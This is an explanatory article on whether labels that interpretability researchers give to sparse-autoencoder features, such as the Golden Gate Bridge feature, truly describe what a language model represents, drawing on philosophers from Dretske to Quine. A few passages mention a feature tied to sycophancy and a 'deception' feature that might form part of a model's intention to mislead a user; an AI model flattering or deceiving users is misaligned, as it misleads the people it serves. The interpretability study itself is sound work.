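# Indeterminacy of interpretation in ascribing concepts and beliefs to AI from internal features

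## What a feature is and how it gets its label

Indeterminacy of interpretation is the thesis that, for some minds, languages or machines, several incompatible interpretations fit all the facts, so nothing makes any one of them uniquely correct. It is stronger than underdetermination, where the available evidence fits several hypotheses but one of them may still be true. Twentieth-century philosophers debated the thesis for human speakers. It now also bears on artificial neural networks, because researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability identify patterns in a network's internal activity, which they call features, and give them names such as "deception", "self" or "true".

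In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) reported a feature called "Golden Gate Bridge" in the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is a direction in the model's internal activity. Activity along this direction is strongest on text that mentions the bridge in English, Japanese, Russian or Greek, and it also rises on pictures of the bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its natural maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, which announced a one-day public demonstration of the altered model, gives more examples. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge in the fog. The announcement calls the feature "the concept of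 the Golden Gate Bridge" and places it in Claude's "mind" (the quotation marks around "mind" are in the original).

The researchers have the concept that the label names, since they read the texts, recognized what the texts had in common, and chose three English words for it. The model may have the concept too, in which case the label describes something the model represents. Or the label may only be the researchers' way of summarizing a range of inputs and outputs, in which case a different label would have worked as well. Which of these is right depends largely on how far the model, rather than the researchers, determines the steps from raw activity to English label.

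### Activity, directions and bases

A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for a token is a list of numbers, or vector, written h. Anthropic does not publish its length for Claude 3 Sonnet, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts it somewhere above 10,000. Templeton and colleagues worked with the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, at a point halfway through the model.

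The simplest way to read such a vector, treating each number as an artificial neuron with its own meaning, mostly fails. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore turned to directions. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across all the numbers, and a state can contain more or less of it. The working assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, it also holds that the whole state is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions, since some concepts seem to occupy curved surfaces in the space of activity, which no single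 direction captures.

The set of directions that a researcher uses to write down the activity is a feature basis, and there is always more than one. Take a network so small that two numbers describe its state, and let that state be h = (3, 1). One researcher describes it along the two axes:

(3, 1) = 3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1)

A colleague prefers the diagonals:

(3, 1) = 2(1, 1) + 1(1, −1)

Both sums are correct, and nothing later in the network depends on which one the researchers write down. Suppose the next step multiplies the state's first number by 1 and its second by 2, then adds the results. Using the first sum, this gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Using the second, the same step gives 3 for the direction (1, 1) and −1 for (1, −1), so the total is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5.

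The labels, however, differ. If the first researcher has named the axes "bridge" and "fog", the state holds three units of bridge and one of fog. The colleague might name the other directions "foggy bridge" and "bridge rather than fog", in which case the same state holds two units of foggy bridge and one of bridge rather than fog.

The general rule takes one line. Set the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D and put the amounts in a list z, so that h = Dz. Then for any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix A⁻¹ exactly undoes,

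h = Dz = (DA)(A⁻¹z)

The columns of DA are a new set of directions, and A⁻¹z gives the new amounts. Because A and A⁻¹ cancel, h stays the same, and so does everything the network computes from h. Infinitely many invertible matrices A exist, and each gives another exact description of the same state.

In some parts of a network, the design picks out certain axes. Barez and colleagues point to the hidden part of a layer's feed-forward block, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so rotating the axes would change the computation. They call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such operation, and Templeton and colleagues accept that, at least to a first approximation, it has no privileged basis. The Golden Gate Bridge direction lies in the residual stream, so something other than the architecture alone must have singled it out.

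### How a sparse autoencoder picks its directions

Researchers instead used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on the recorded activity of the large one. Its use rests on the linear hypothesis and on superposition, the hypothesis that the model uses far more directions than its vector has numbers, which is possible because only a few are active at a time. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.

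To train an SAE, the researchers run the model over a large body of text and save the vector h at each token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns h into a much longer list z:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

Training adjusts the numbers in W and b, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the list:

ĥ = Dz + c

Here c is a constant offset. The columns of D, written d₁, d₂ and so on, are the learned directions, and together they make up the SAE's dictionary. Training searches for the values of W, b, D and c that make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the saved vectors:

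loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total feature activity, and λ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each amount by the length of its direction because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every amount and stretching every direction to match.

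The two-number network shows what the penalty does. Writing the state (3, 0) along the axes takes one direction and gives a penalty of 3. Along the diagonals, the same state is 1.5(1, 1) + 1.5(1, −1), and since each diagonal has length √2, the penalty is about 4.24. For the state (2, 2), the penalty is 4 along the axes and about 2.83 along the diagonals. Training therefore favors the axes if the text mostly produces states like (3, 0), and the diagonals if it mostly produces states like (2, 2). All bases are equivalent algebraically, but the penalty favors the one that describes the network's activity most compactly.

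Researchers choose to prefer economical descriptions, and that preference is reasonable. Templeton and colleagues say that they have no "ground truth" objective, that they use the loss as a proxy for interpretability, and that they do not know how best to balance reconstruction against sparsity. Other researchers have changed the criterion. Barez and colleagues describe Top-k SAEs, which drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each feature. Both methods are motivated partly by the fact that the original penalty lowers the activations even of features that are clearly present. Retraining on the same data can also produce a different dictionary.

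Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million directions. Fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token. The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so up to 35% may lie outside the dictionary. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the directions were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use.

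### From direction to label

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, and it had no label when training ended. To label it, the researchers run a large collection of text through the model and keep the passages on which the feature is most active. A person or a language model then reads those passages and writes a short description of what they share.

The last step is to score the description. Templeton and colleagues had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand passages per feature on a scale from 0, where the description is unrelated to the passage, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature. In a separate test, Opus wrote the descriptions and used them to predict how active each feature would be on text it had not seen. Its predictions were markedly better for 100 randomly chosen features than for 100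 randomly chosen neurons, which is good evidence that the SAE had found something more orderly than neurons. Chalmers finds it somewhat questionable to have one Claude model supply the ground truth for interpreting another. This matters here because a grader that shares the labeler's categories will tend to approve labels drawn from them.

Describing a feature often takes several attempts. One feature fired on a misspelled variable name in a Python program, which suggested the label "typo", but it did not fire on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also fired on the misspelling in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It then fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function, which involved no misspelling. Templeton and colleagues settled on "code error". This procedure is sound and rules out bad guesses quickly, but it can only eliminate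 descriptions that somebody thought to try.

It is unclear how much of a feature's activation range its label should cover. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while the weaker ones include other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that by Anthropic's own scoring, a typical passage that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The post argues that naming the feature for its extremes is like naming water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues answer that the largest activations have the most effect on what the model does, and they offer several explanations for the rest. Weak activity might express low confidence that the bridge is present, or a loose association with it. The SAE might have separated the directions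 badly, or the label might be slightly wrong. These explanations have very different consequences for the name, and the scores are not enough to tell which is right. The scores are also little help in judging how reliably the feature fires when the text really is about the bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure. As a basic check, they fed the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and this feature was the most active each time.

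These methods all describe a feature by what activates it. Shu and colleagues also survey methods that instead list the words whose output vectors align best with the feature's direction, which are roughly the words the feature makes the model more likely to produce. These output-based descriptions seem to be better at predicting what the model will write. The two approaches may give the same feature different labels.

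A researcher building a probe chooses the label first, say "cat", then gathers examples with and without cats and trains a simple classifier to distinguish them using the model's internal activity. If the classifier is linear, its weights define a direction in the space of that activity, and the direction takes the label the researcher chose. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it.

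An intervention tests whether the model uses a feature. The researcher adds more of a direction to the model's activity, holds it at a chosen value or removes it, then watches the output. When Templeton and colleagues set the code-error feature to a high value on a correct program, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they set it far below zero on a faulty program, the model gave the output that the program would have produced without the bug. Chalmers links probes to the idea that a state's content comes from the information it carries about its causes, and interventions to the idea that content comes from how the system uses the state.

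### Vehicle, content and attitude

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a component inside the model and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. Even careful definitions tend to combine the two. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is associated with a concept, and that both predicts the concept's presence or expression and causally affects it.

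For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the vehicle is direction 31,164,353, which anyone with access to the model can measure as precisely as they like. The content is harder to determine, and candidates include the bridge, the English phrase "Golden Gate Bridge", and the topic of a passage. The feature's responses to Greek text and to pictures are strong evidence against the English phrase. They help much less in deciding between the bridge and the topic, because a passage or picture that involves one nearly always involves the other. There may also be no good English word for the content, since Barez and colleagues allow that a network can have concepts that people have no description for.

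Even when a feature's content is identified correctly, a reader may take it to be more than it is. Chalmers distinguishes concepts, such as *Golden Gate Bridge* or *large*, from propositions, such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*, which can be true or false. A list of active concepts does not determine a proposition, because it leaves out how the concepts combine. For example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". Adding a feature for negation to the list would not be enough, because "feed humans, don't kill them" and "kill humans, don't feed them" draw on the same four concepts.

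A system can take different attitudes toward the same proposition, such as belief, desire, intention and supposition. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes. Williams and colleagues note that believing the house is on fire is quite different from intending to bring that about. Two AI systems might likewise share every concept, and even the proposition, when one represents an earthquake as having happened and the other has an earthquake as its goal.

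Some labels may describe a trait of the model's behavior rather than a content that the feature represents. Templeton and colleagues connect a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet with sycophancy, but Chalmers observes that a system can flatter people without possessing the concept of flattery. A feature labeled "deception" might respond to the topic of deception in a text, carry the proposition that some character is lying, or form part of the model's own intention to mislead a user. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

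## The view that the content belongs to the model

Templeton and colleagues relabeled a feature from "typo" to "code error" after further tests. It is natural to describe this as correcting a mistake about the model.

On this view, a state inside the model represents what it does because of what causes it, what the model does with it, how training produced it, or how it relates to the model's other states. A label for a feature is true if it matches the content that these facts fix, whatever researchers would like to call the feature. Philosophers call these theories naturalistic because they explain representation in terms of physical processes. Most of them assign content to one state at a time. Others assign it to the relations among states, which is attractive here because relations can survive a change of feature basis.

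### Information, causes and functions

Informational theories start from the fact that one thing can be a sign of another. Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more likely where there is smoke. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) review the main versions in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Fred Dretske required a sign to make what it indicates certain, given the right background conditions, while later authors require only that the sign make it more likely. Neural networks easily meet the weaker requirement. If a probe can detect from a model's activity alone whether the input mentions a cat, the activity carries information about whether it does.

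But the activity also carries information about many other things, including everything that tends to go along with cats. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that if X carries information about Y, then Y carries information about X. Representation doesn't work this way, since a city does not represent its street map even though the map represents the city.

Causal theories supply a direction, because they tie a state's content to what causes it. They can explain why a photograph shows one identical twin and not the other, although it looks equally like both. Their implications are less clear for a model trained only on text, which has had no direct contact with the things it processes text about, such as cats. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a long causal chain still connects cats to the model, because cats cause people to write about them and this writing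 shapes the model. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, doubts that such chains are tight enough to ground content, because people often write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional.

On teleological theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, even on occasions when it fails to track it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. In living things, functions come from natural selection. Much of the recent work on language models draws on a theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea that combines several of these ideas. On this theory, representations are internal states whose exploitable relations to the world and role in internal processing both serve some task or function.

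### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas like these into experiments. An input s goes into the network, which produces a vector h(s) partway through and then an output. Let Z be a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The network's activity represents Z if it meets three conditions:

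- **Information:** the activity carries information about Z.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activity on a given input can, at least in principle, get Z wrong.

Harding tests the information condition with a probe. The amount of information that the activity carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activity and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy loss, is never smaller than H(Z | h). Subtracting the error from H(Z) therefore gives a minimum for the information. If half of a set of passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new passages shows that the activity carries at least about 0.8 bits.

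To test for use, the researcher changes h(s) so that probes for Z become less certain while probes for other properties predict nearly what they did before. Nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so Harding requires the change to work on every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. The output should then get worse in a way that fits Z. Suppose Z is whether a verb's subject is singular, and the model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If the model uses the information about Z, removing it should bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch to "was" might make the output worse, but it would not be evidence that the model had been using the distinction between singular and plural.

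The last condition concerns mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can shift BERT's internal activity toward "noun" without changing anything else. If the explanation is right, BERT should become more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

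There is good evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge feature carries information about the bridge, at least at high activations, which occur almost only on references to it. The evidence that the model uses this information is less complete. Artificially increasing the feature's activation changed what the model wrote, but Harding's test involves removing the information while leaving the rest of the model's state unchanged, then checking whether the model gets worse at questions about the bridge. The code-error feature comes closer to passing this test, because reducing its activation made the model treat a faulty program as a sound one.

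Better evidence of misrepresentation would be a mistake the model makes without intervention. Suppose the model reads about the Brooklyn Bridge, the Golden Gate feature activates, and the model starts describing San Francisco. If turning the feature down made the model describe New York again, there would be a good case that the feature had misrepresented the Brooklyn Bridge as the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude's claim to be the bridge when researchers turn the feature up is weaker evidence, because the researchers caused the error.

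Harding does not offer the conditions as a strict definition of representation, and she allows that they will sometimes fail to pick out one content. If no intervention can change the information about one property without changing the information about another, it may be genuinely indeterminate which of the two the activity represents. This could apply to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which might represent either the bridge or the topic of a passage. To separate them, a researcher needs text that mentions the bridge but is about something else, such as an invoice that names it once, and then an intervention that changes the information about one but not the other.

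### The evidence that language models represent

Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the thing represented, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behavior. "Robust" means that the behavior would survive small changes in circumstances. The last two conditions keep the account from counting everything as a representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the printing works, but a driver's use of the map has nothing to do with ink, so the map does not represent the ink.

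Yetman takes the main alternative to be that a language model is a vast look-up table that matches stored inputs to stored outputs. The best evidence against this comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists included no rules and no mention of a board. The model learned to produce legal moves 99.99% of the time. When the researchers retrained it with a quarter of the game tree missing and tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, though it could not have looked up the missing positions.

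Goldstein and Levinstein use the same model to argue about its internal states. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. Li and colleagues also edited the model's activity so that the probe would classify a square differently, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. They did this to rule out the possibility that the model merely stores the list of moves and the probe, having learned the rules, computes the board itself. Goldstein and Levinstein mention other work suggesting that the model uses thousands of narrow rules to get from the board to its moves. This makes its reasoning look less impressive, but the model still represents the board.

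This is about the best evidence available, because the researchers know the true state of the board, the probe reads it from the network's activity, and editing that activity changes the moves. If any label is true of a network, "this square is black" seems to be. The case is also unusually easy, since a square has only three possible states and the rules fix what follows from each. Yetman argues that larger language models represent something, but deliberately leaves open what, including whether it is only text or also the world that the text describes. That conclusion rules out the view that these models are only look-up tables, but it does not yet support any particular label.

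Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, defend the label on the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They first cite the feature's sensitivity to the bridge across languages and pictures. A "bridge" or "famous landmark" feature would also respond in these cases, so they add specificity, meaning that the feature reaches its strongest activations only when the Golden Gate Bridge is present. Finally, steering shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

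Their argument gives good reason to reject "bridge" and "landmark" as labels for the strong activations, but it leaves open the choice between the bridge and the topic. The steering result also needs some caution. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) notes that steering usually pushes a feature to levels it would not otherwise reach and often makes the model produce nonsense, though he accepts that successful steering suggests the feature has a causal role. Even a secure label would not be enough to ascribe a belief, because *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adds further conditions, such as coherence.

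### Cats, and foxes at dusk

Suppose a state in a vision model fires on cats and also on foxes at dusk. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents cats or foxes at dusk, and firing on a fox is not a mistake, even though it seems obvious that the state represents cats and is wrong about the foxes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, treat it as a test for any theory of content. They add a related difficulty, also from Fodor. A chain of causes connects the animal to the state, including the light the animal reflects, and correlation alone does not determine which of these causes the state represents.

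A researcher who trains a probe can easily miss the problem, because the training pictures have to be labeled in advance. If the researcher labels foxes "not a cat", every fox that triggers the probe looks like an error, but it is an error only relative to those labels. The same question arises without a probe for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, since its weak activations on other bridges could be mistakes or correct responses to a broader content.

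Fodor's answer, as Goldstein and Levinstein report it, is that some causes depend on others. A mule painted with stripes can trigger the concept *zebra* only because zebras do, whereas zebras would still trigger it even if painted mules did not. One could try to check for this dependence in a network by retraining the model until cats no longer trigger the state, then seeing whether foxes still do. This may well not work, because the model might recognize both animals by the same cues, such as pointed ears. Stopping either animal from triggering the state would then stop the other too, so the dependence would run both ways.

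The reply that appeals to function is more promising. On a teleological theory, the state represents cats because it was kept for responding to cats. It wasn't kept for responding to foxes at dusk, so those responses are errors even if they happen every evening.

The appeal to function rules out the fox at dusk, but it does not settle whether a toad's or frog's visual state represents flies, food or small dark moving objects. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the philosopher Karen Neander's account, on which the toad's state represents small, dark, moving objects because evolution gave it the function of responding to them. Williams, following Shea, describes the similar case of the frog differently. Frogs kept snapping at little black flying things because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious, so a frog that catches an inedible black speck has failed. On Neander's account, a toad's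 visual state would be correct about such a speck, although the two animals have much the same history.

Yetman avoids part of this dispute by dropping Harding's misrepresentation condition. A map of Toronto with correct highways and wrong side streets works well for a highway driver, while a driver who holds an accurate map upside down gets lost. Yetman concludes that accuracy and success are not linked closely enough to build error into the definition. This is a fair point about maps, but without the condition, the label "cat or fox at dusk" meets the four remaining conditions as well as "cat" does, so an account meant to choose between the two labels needs some standard of error.

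### What training selects for

Language models did not evolve as animals did, so the function must come from something else, and the obvious candidate is training. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training keeps the weights that lower the loss much as natural selection keeps the traits that help an organism survive. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and training adjustments are not, since both processes produce a standard by which the result can succeed or fail. Beckmann and Queloz agree, and add that an activation outside a feature's acquired function then counts as an error.

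The philosopher Donald Davidson's story of Swampman illustrates an odd consequence of tying content to history. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact copy of a man. The copy has no history, so on a strict teleological theory his states represent nothing. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts this for the moment of creation but holds that Swampman's states would gain content as he learned from experience. The AI counterpart would be a file of random numbers that happened to match Claude's weights exactly. The two models would behave alike and have the same features, but only Claude would have a feature representing the Golden Gate Bridge. On this theory, a researcher needs to know how a model was trained, as well as its weights and activity, to establish a feature's label.

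Williams points out that pre-training rewards a language model only for how well it predicts the next token in existing text. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that went on completing "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would still be predicting well, because that is what people would write, even though the answer would be wrong.

Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a reward model trained on their choices guides further training. Raters judge whether an answer is helpful or honest, so they consider what it means. Williams concludes that this training can give a model the task of answering truthfully, and therefore states whose function is to correspond to the world. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves room for another interpretation because raters reward what they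 believe to be true. If most of them thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favor "Sydney", and one could equally say that the model's function was to track what raters accept.

A model's overall task does not settle the content of each internal state either. Williams gives the example of a purely pre-trained model imitating someone who is bad at geography. It might start from a representation of the real capitals and then adjust the answer to be suitably wrong. Its overall task would be predicting text, but one of its intermediate states would represent the world. Another model might perform the same task using only facts about which words occur together.

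Harding stipulates the task, which is sensible for running experiments. Williams does not want to follow her, and he has a point if the content is supposed to belong to the model. If the task fixes the content and the researcher picks the task, then the content again depends on the researcher's preferences.

### Content as position among other states

The views discussed so far assign content to one state at a time. In the philosopher Paul Churchland's alternative, often called state-space semantics, a pattern of activity in a group of neurons is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and its meaning depends on where it lies relative to other points. The state for orange represents orange partly because it lies between the states for red and yellow.

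Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that "close together" means nothing until someone specifies the dimensions. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) reconstruct the argument in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*. Fodor and Lepore assumed that the dimensions would themselves have meanings, such as blueness or height, so Churchland would have to explain why some meanings serve as dimensions while others are only points in the space. They also asked how anyone could compare two brains or networks whose spaces have different dimensions, or different numbers of them. Without a way to do so, two people could never share a meaning.

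In the models that Grindrod and colleagues discuss, the dimensions have no meanings to begin with. They give a toy example in which each word gets a vector counting how often it appears near "paws", "bark" and "wing":

| | paws | bark | wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| cat | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 0 | 10 | 47 |

A standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here it comes to about 0.61 for dog and cat, 0.21 for dog and bird, and 0.06 for cat and bird. The columns only count neighboring words, yet the rows place dogs nearer to cats than to birds. If someone now rotates the whole space, every number in the table changes and every cosine stays the same, because for any rotation Q

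(Qx) · (Qy) = x · y

Grindrod and colleagues hold that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and that the coordinates are only one way of writing those relations down, so the choice of axes does not affect the meaning.

The same idea helps compare two networks. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed a measure in 2000. They gave both networks the same inputs, recorded the distance between every pair of internal states in each, and calculated how well the two lists of distances correlated. If the distances for red–orange, orange–blue and red–blue are 1, 4 and 5 in one network and 2, 8 and 10 in another, the correlation is perfect, even if one network has three neurons and the other has fifty. Networks they trained to classify colors had very similar lists, although the networks differed in size and received the colors in different codes. This answers the objection that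 such comparisons are impossible.

Researchers now use many measures of this kind. Landau and Keren discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models become more alike in their internal geometry as they improve because they are all approaching the structure of reality. They also report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) found more opportunities for accidental matches in larger models. Correcting for this removed much of the similarity, though some agreement in local structure remained. *Mind over metrics*, an article in The Transmitter, says there are now too many competing measures, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that researchers draw wrong conclusions about mechanism from similarity scores. Two networks can be compared, but how alike they are depends partly on the measure.

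Another problem is that, although rotation preserves the distances between states, some other changes alter them without affecting the network's behavior. In the two-number network from the previous section, the state (0, 1) is closer to (0, 0) than (2, 0) is. Suppose we multiply the second number by 10 throughout the network and divide the next step's weight on it by 10, from 2 to 0.2. Every output stays the same, but (0, 1) becomes (0, 10), so (2, 0) is now closer to (0, 0). Anyone who thinks the distances determine meaning therefore has to explain why the distances they use are the right ones.

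### Holism and sparse autoencoder features

Holism about meaning is the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many other words. Sparse autoencoders seem to undermine this view because they break a word's vector into apparently separate features. Perhaps the vector for "king" is just *masculine* plus *royal* plus *leader*, and its distance from "queen" follows from those features.

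Grindrod objects that rebuilding a state out of features does not show that the features are parts of its meaning. Printed words could also be rebuilt from reusable strips of print, and the strips would not be parts of the words' meaning. He examined the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, which he chose because only four features contributed noticeably. They were for forms of the word "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. Nearly all of the contribution comes from the first, which is hardly simpler than the word it is supposed to explain. Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on the same level as words, each with its own place in the network of similarities. On this view, a label like "Golden Gate Bridge" can still be true, as shorthand for the feature's place among its neighbors.

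Grindrod then raises a difficulty for his own proposal. Features are directions, and between any two directions there is a third. If every direction is a feature, there are infinitely many features, and they no longer form a network of separate nodes. He answers that most directions in between mean nothing, since nobody expects a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*. This is plausible, but it relies on human intuitions about which meanings are possible, so the proposal depends on an interpreter, which it was meant to avoid. If the model can have concepts that people lack, those intuitions are a poor guide to which of its directions are features.

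### Can structure alone fix content?

Structural theories are also attractive because a good match between a model's states and some part of the world seems to need an explanation. Artiga (2026) notes that philosophers use structural representation to answer critics who think cognitive science can do without representations. But a match can be too easy to find. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that several different sets of properties can share one structure, so structure alone does not determine which of them a state refers to. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman made the stronger point that, given enough objects of any kind, there is always some way of relating them that has the structure one is looking for.

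Suppose twelve internal states form a perfect circle and correspond to twelve evenly spaced hues. Shifting every hue one place around the circle preserves all the distances, so the circle's structure doesn't determine which state represents red. The same circle also fits the months of the year and the hours on a clock. A defender can reply that real domains are much less regular. Human color space is lopsided, a vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, and a large irregular structure is unlikely to fit a second domain by chance.

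An experiment cited by Yetman and by Goldstein and Levinstein suggests that examples are needed, as well as structure, to settle which name goes with which color. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 sixty examples matching color names to numerical codes, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and asked about colors from elsewhere. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the examples were shuffled. They then rotated the whole color space, so that each name went with the wrong code but the relations stayed the same. The model did just as well, at 36%. This is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned the structure of color. It is also evidence that the examples in the prompt, rather than the structure, determined which code went with which name, because the model applied the structure equally well to the false assignment.

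Williams therefore holds that a structural match grounds content only if the system exploits it. The processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the outside structure. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this match would not ground content, because it plays no part in the frog's success at catching flies.

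Some evidence suggests that language models are sensitive to relations in this way. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that models answer questions about capitals partly by adding a particular vector to the state for the country. When they took the vector that led from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it to the state for China, the model's output moved toward "Beijing". The method had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this vector cannot be the whole mechanism.

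It is harder to show that a model's success depends on its internal states matching the world. Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed models' internal states away from the true coordinates of cities, and the models became worse at saying which country a city was in. Williams points out that they did not test the obvious alternative, that the models rely on which words occur together in text. Because people write about the world, the pattern of words resembles it, so a model that used only this pattern would seem to match both the text and the world.

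He proposes a way to decide between the two patterns, which disagree in some places. For example, "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". A researcher could adjust the model's internal geometry to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust it to fit the word pattern instead, and see which change helps the model more at its task. On his view, the model represents whichever structure matters to its success, regardless of the researcher's preferences.

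The experiment works only because the two patterns differ somewhere. If they matched perfectly, no adjustment could favor one over the other. W. V. Quine used what he called proxy functions to argue that a perfectly matching alternative is always available.

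## The view that no fact settles what a feature means

The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that the only facts about what words mean are facts about how people are disposed to use them, and that many incompatible translations fit those facts equally well. He rejected the common view that translation matches words to meanings that already exist. In his essay *Ontological Relativity* (1968), quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he compared that view to a museum in which the meanings are exhibits and the words are labels, so that changing languages changes only the labels.

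If Quine's argument carries over to features, nothing makes "Golden Gate Bridge" the right label for a feature rather than some incompatible alternative, and no further experiment will change that. This would undermine the tempting view that the model has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge and researchers have to find the right label for it.

### Radical translation

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist who has to translate the language of a people no outsider has met. Quine calls this radical translation. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess, then tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations and noting whether the speaker agrees.

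Even this takes some guesswork, because the linguist doesn't yet know the words for yes and no. If people answer either "Evet" or "Yok", the linguist can repeat their own remarks back to them, and the more common answer is probably "yes".

The linguist can eventually work out the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai", which consists of the sensory stimulations that would prompt the speaker to agree and those that would prompt the speaker to disagree. If the same stimulations would prompt an English speaker to agree or disagree with "Rabbit", the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning. The linguist might be wrong about whether they match, but there is a fact that settles it. Similarly, there is a fact about which inputs activate a feature and which do not. Quine's argument does not cast doubt on the claim that direction 31,164,353 is most active on references to the bridge.

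The problem arises when the linguist treats "gavagai" as a term, that is, a word that applies to objects. It might apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on its rabbit, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and its current stage, so the speaker will agree to "Gavagai?" in the same situations whichever of these the word applies to. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at a rabbit part and a rabbit stage.

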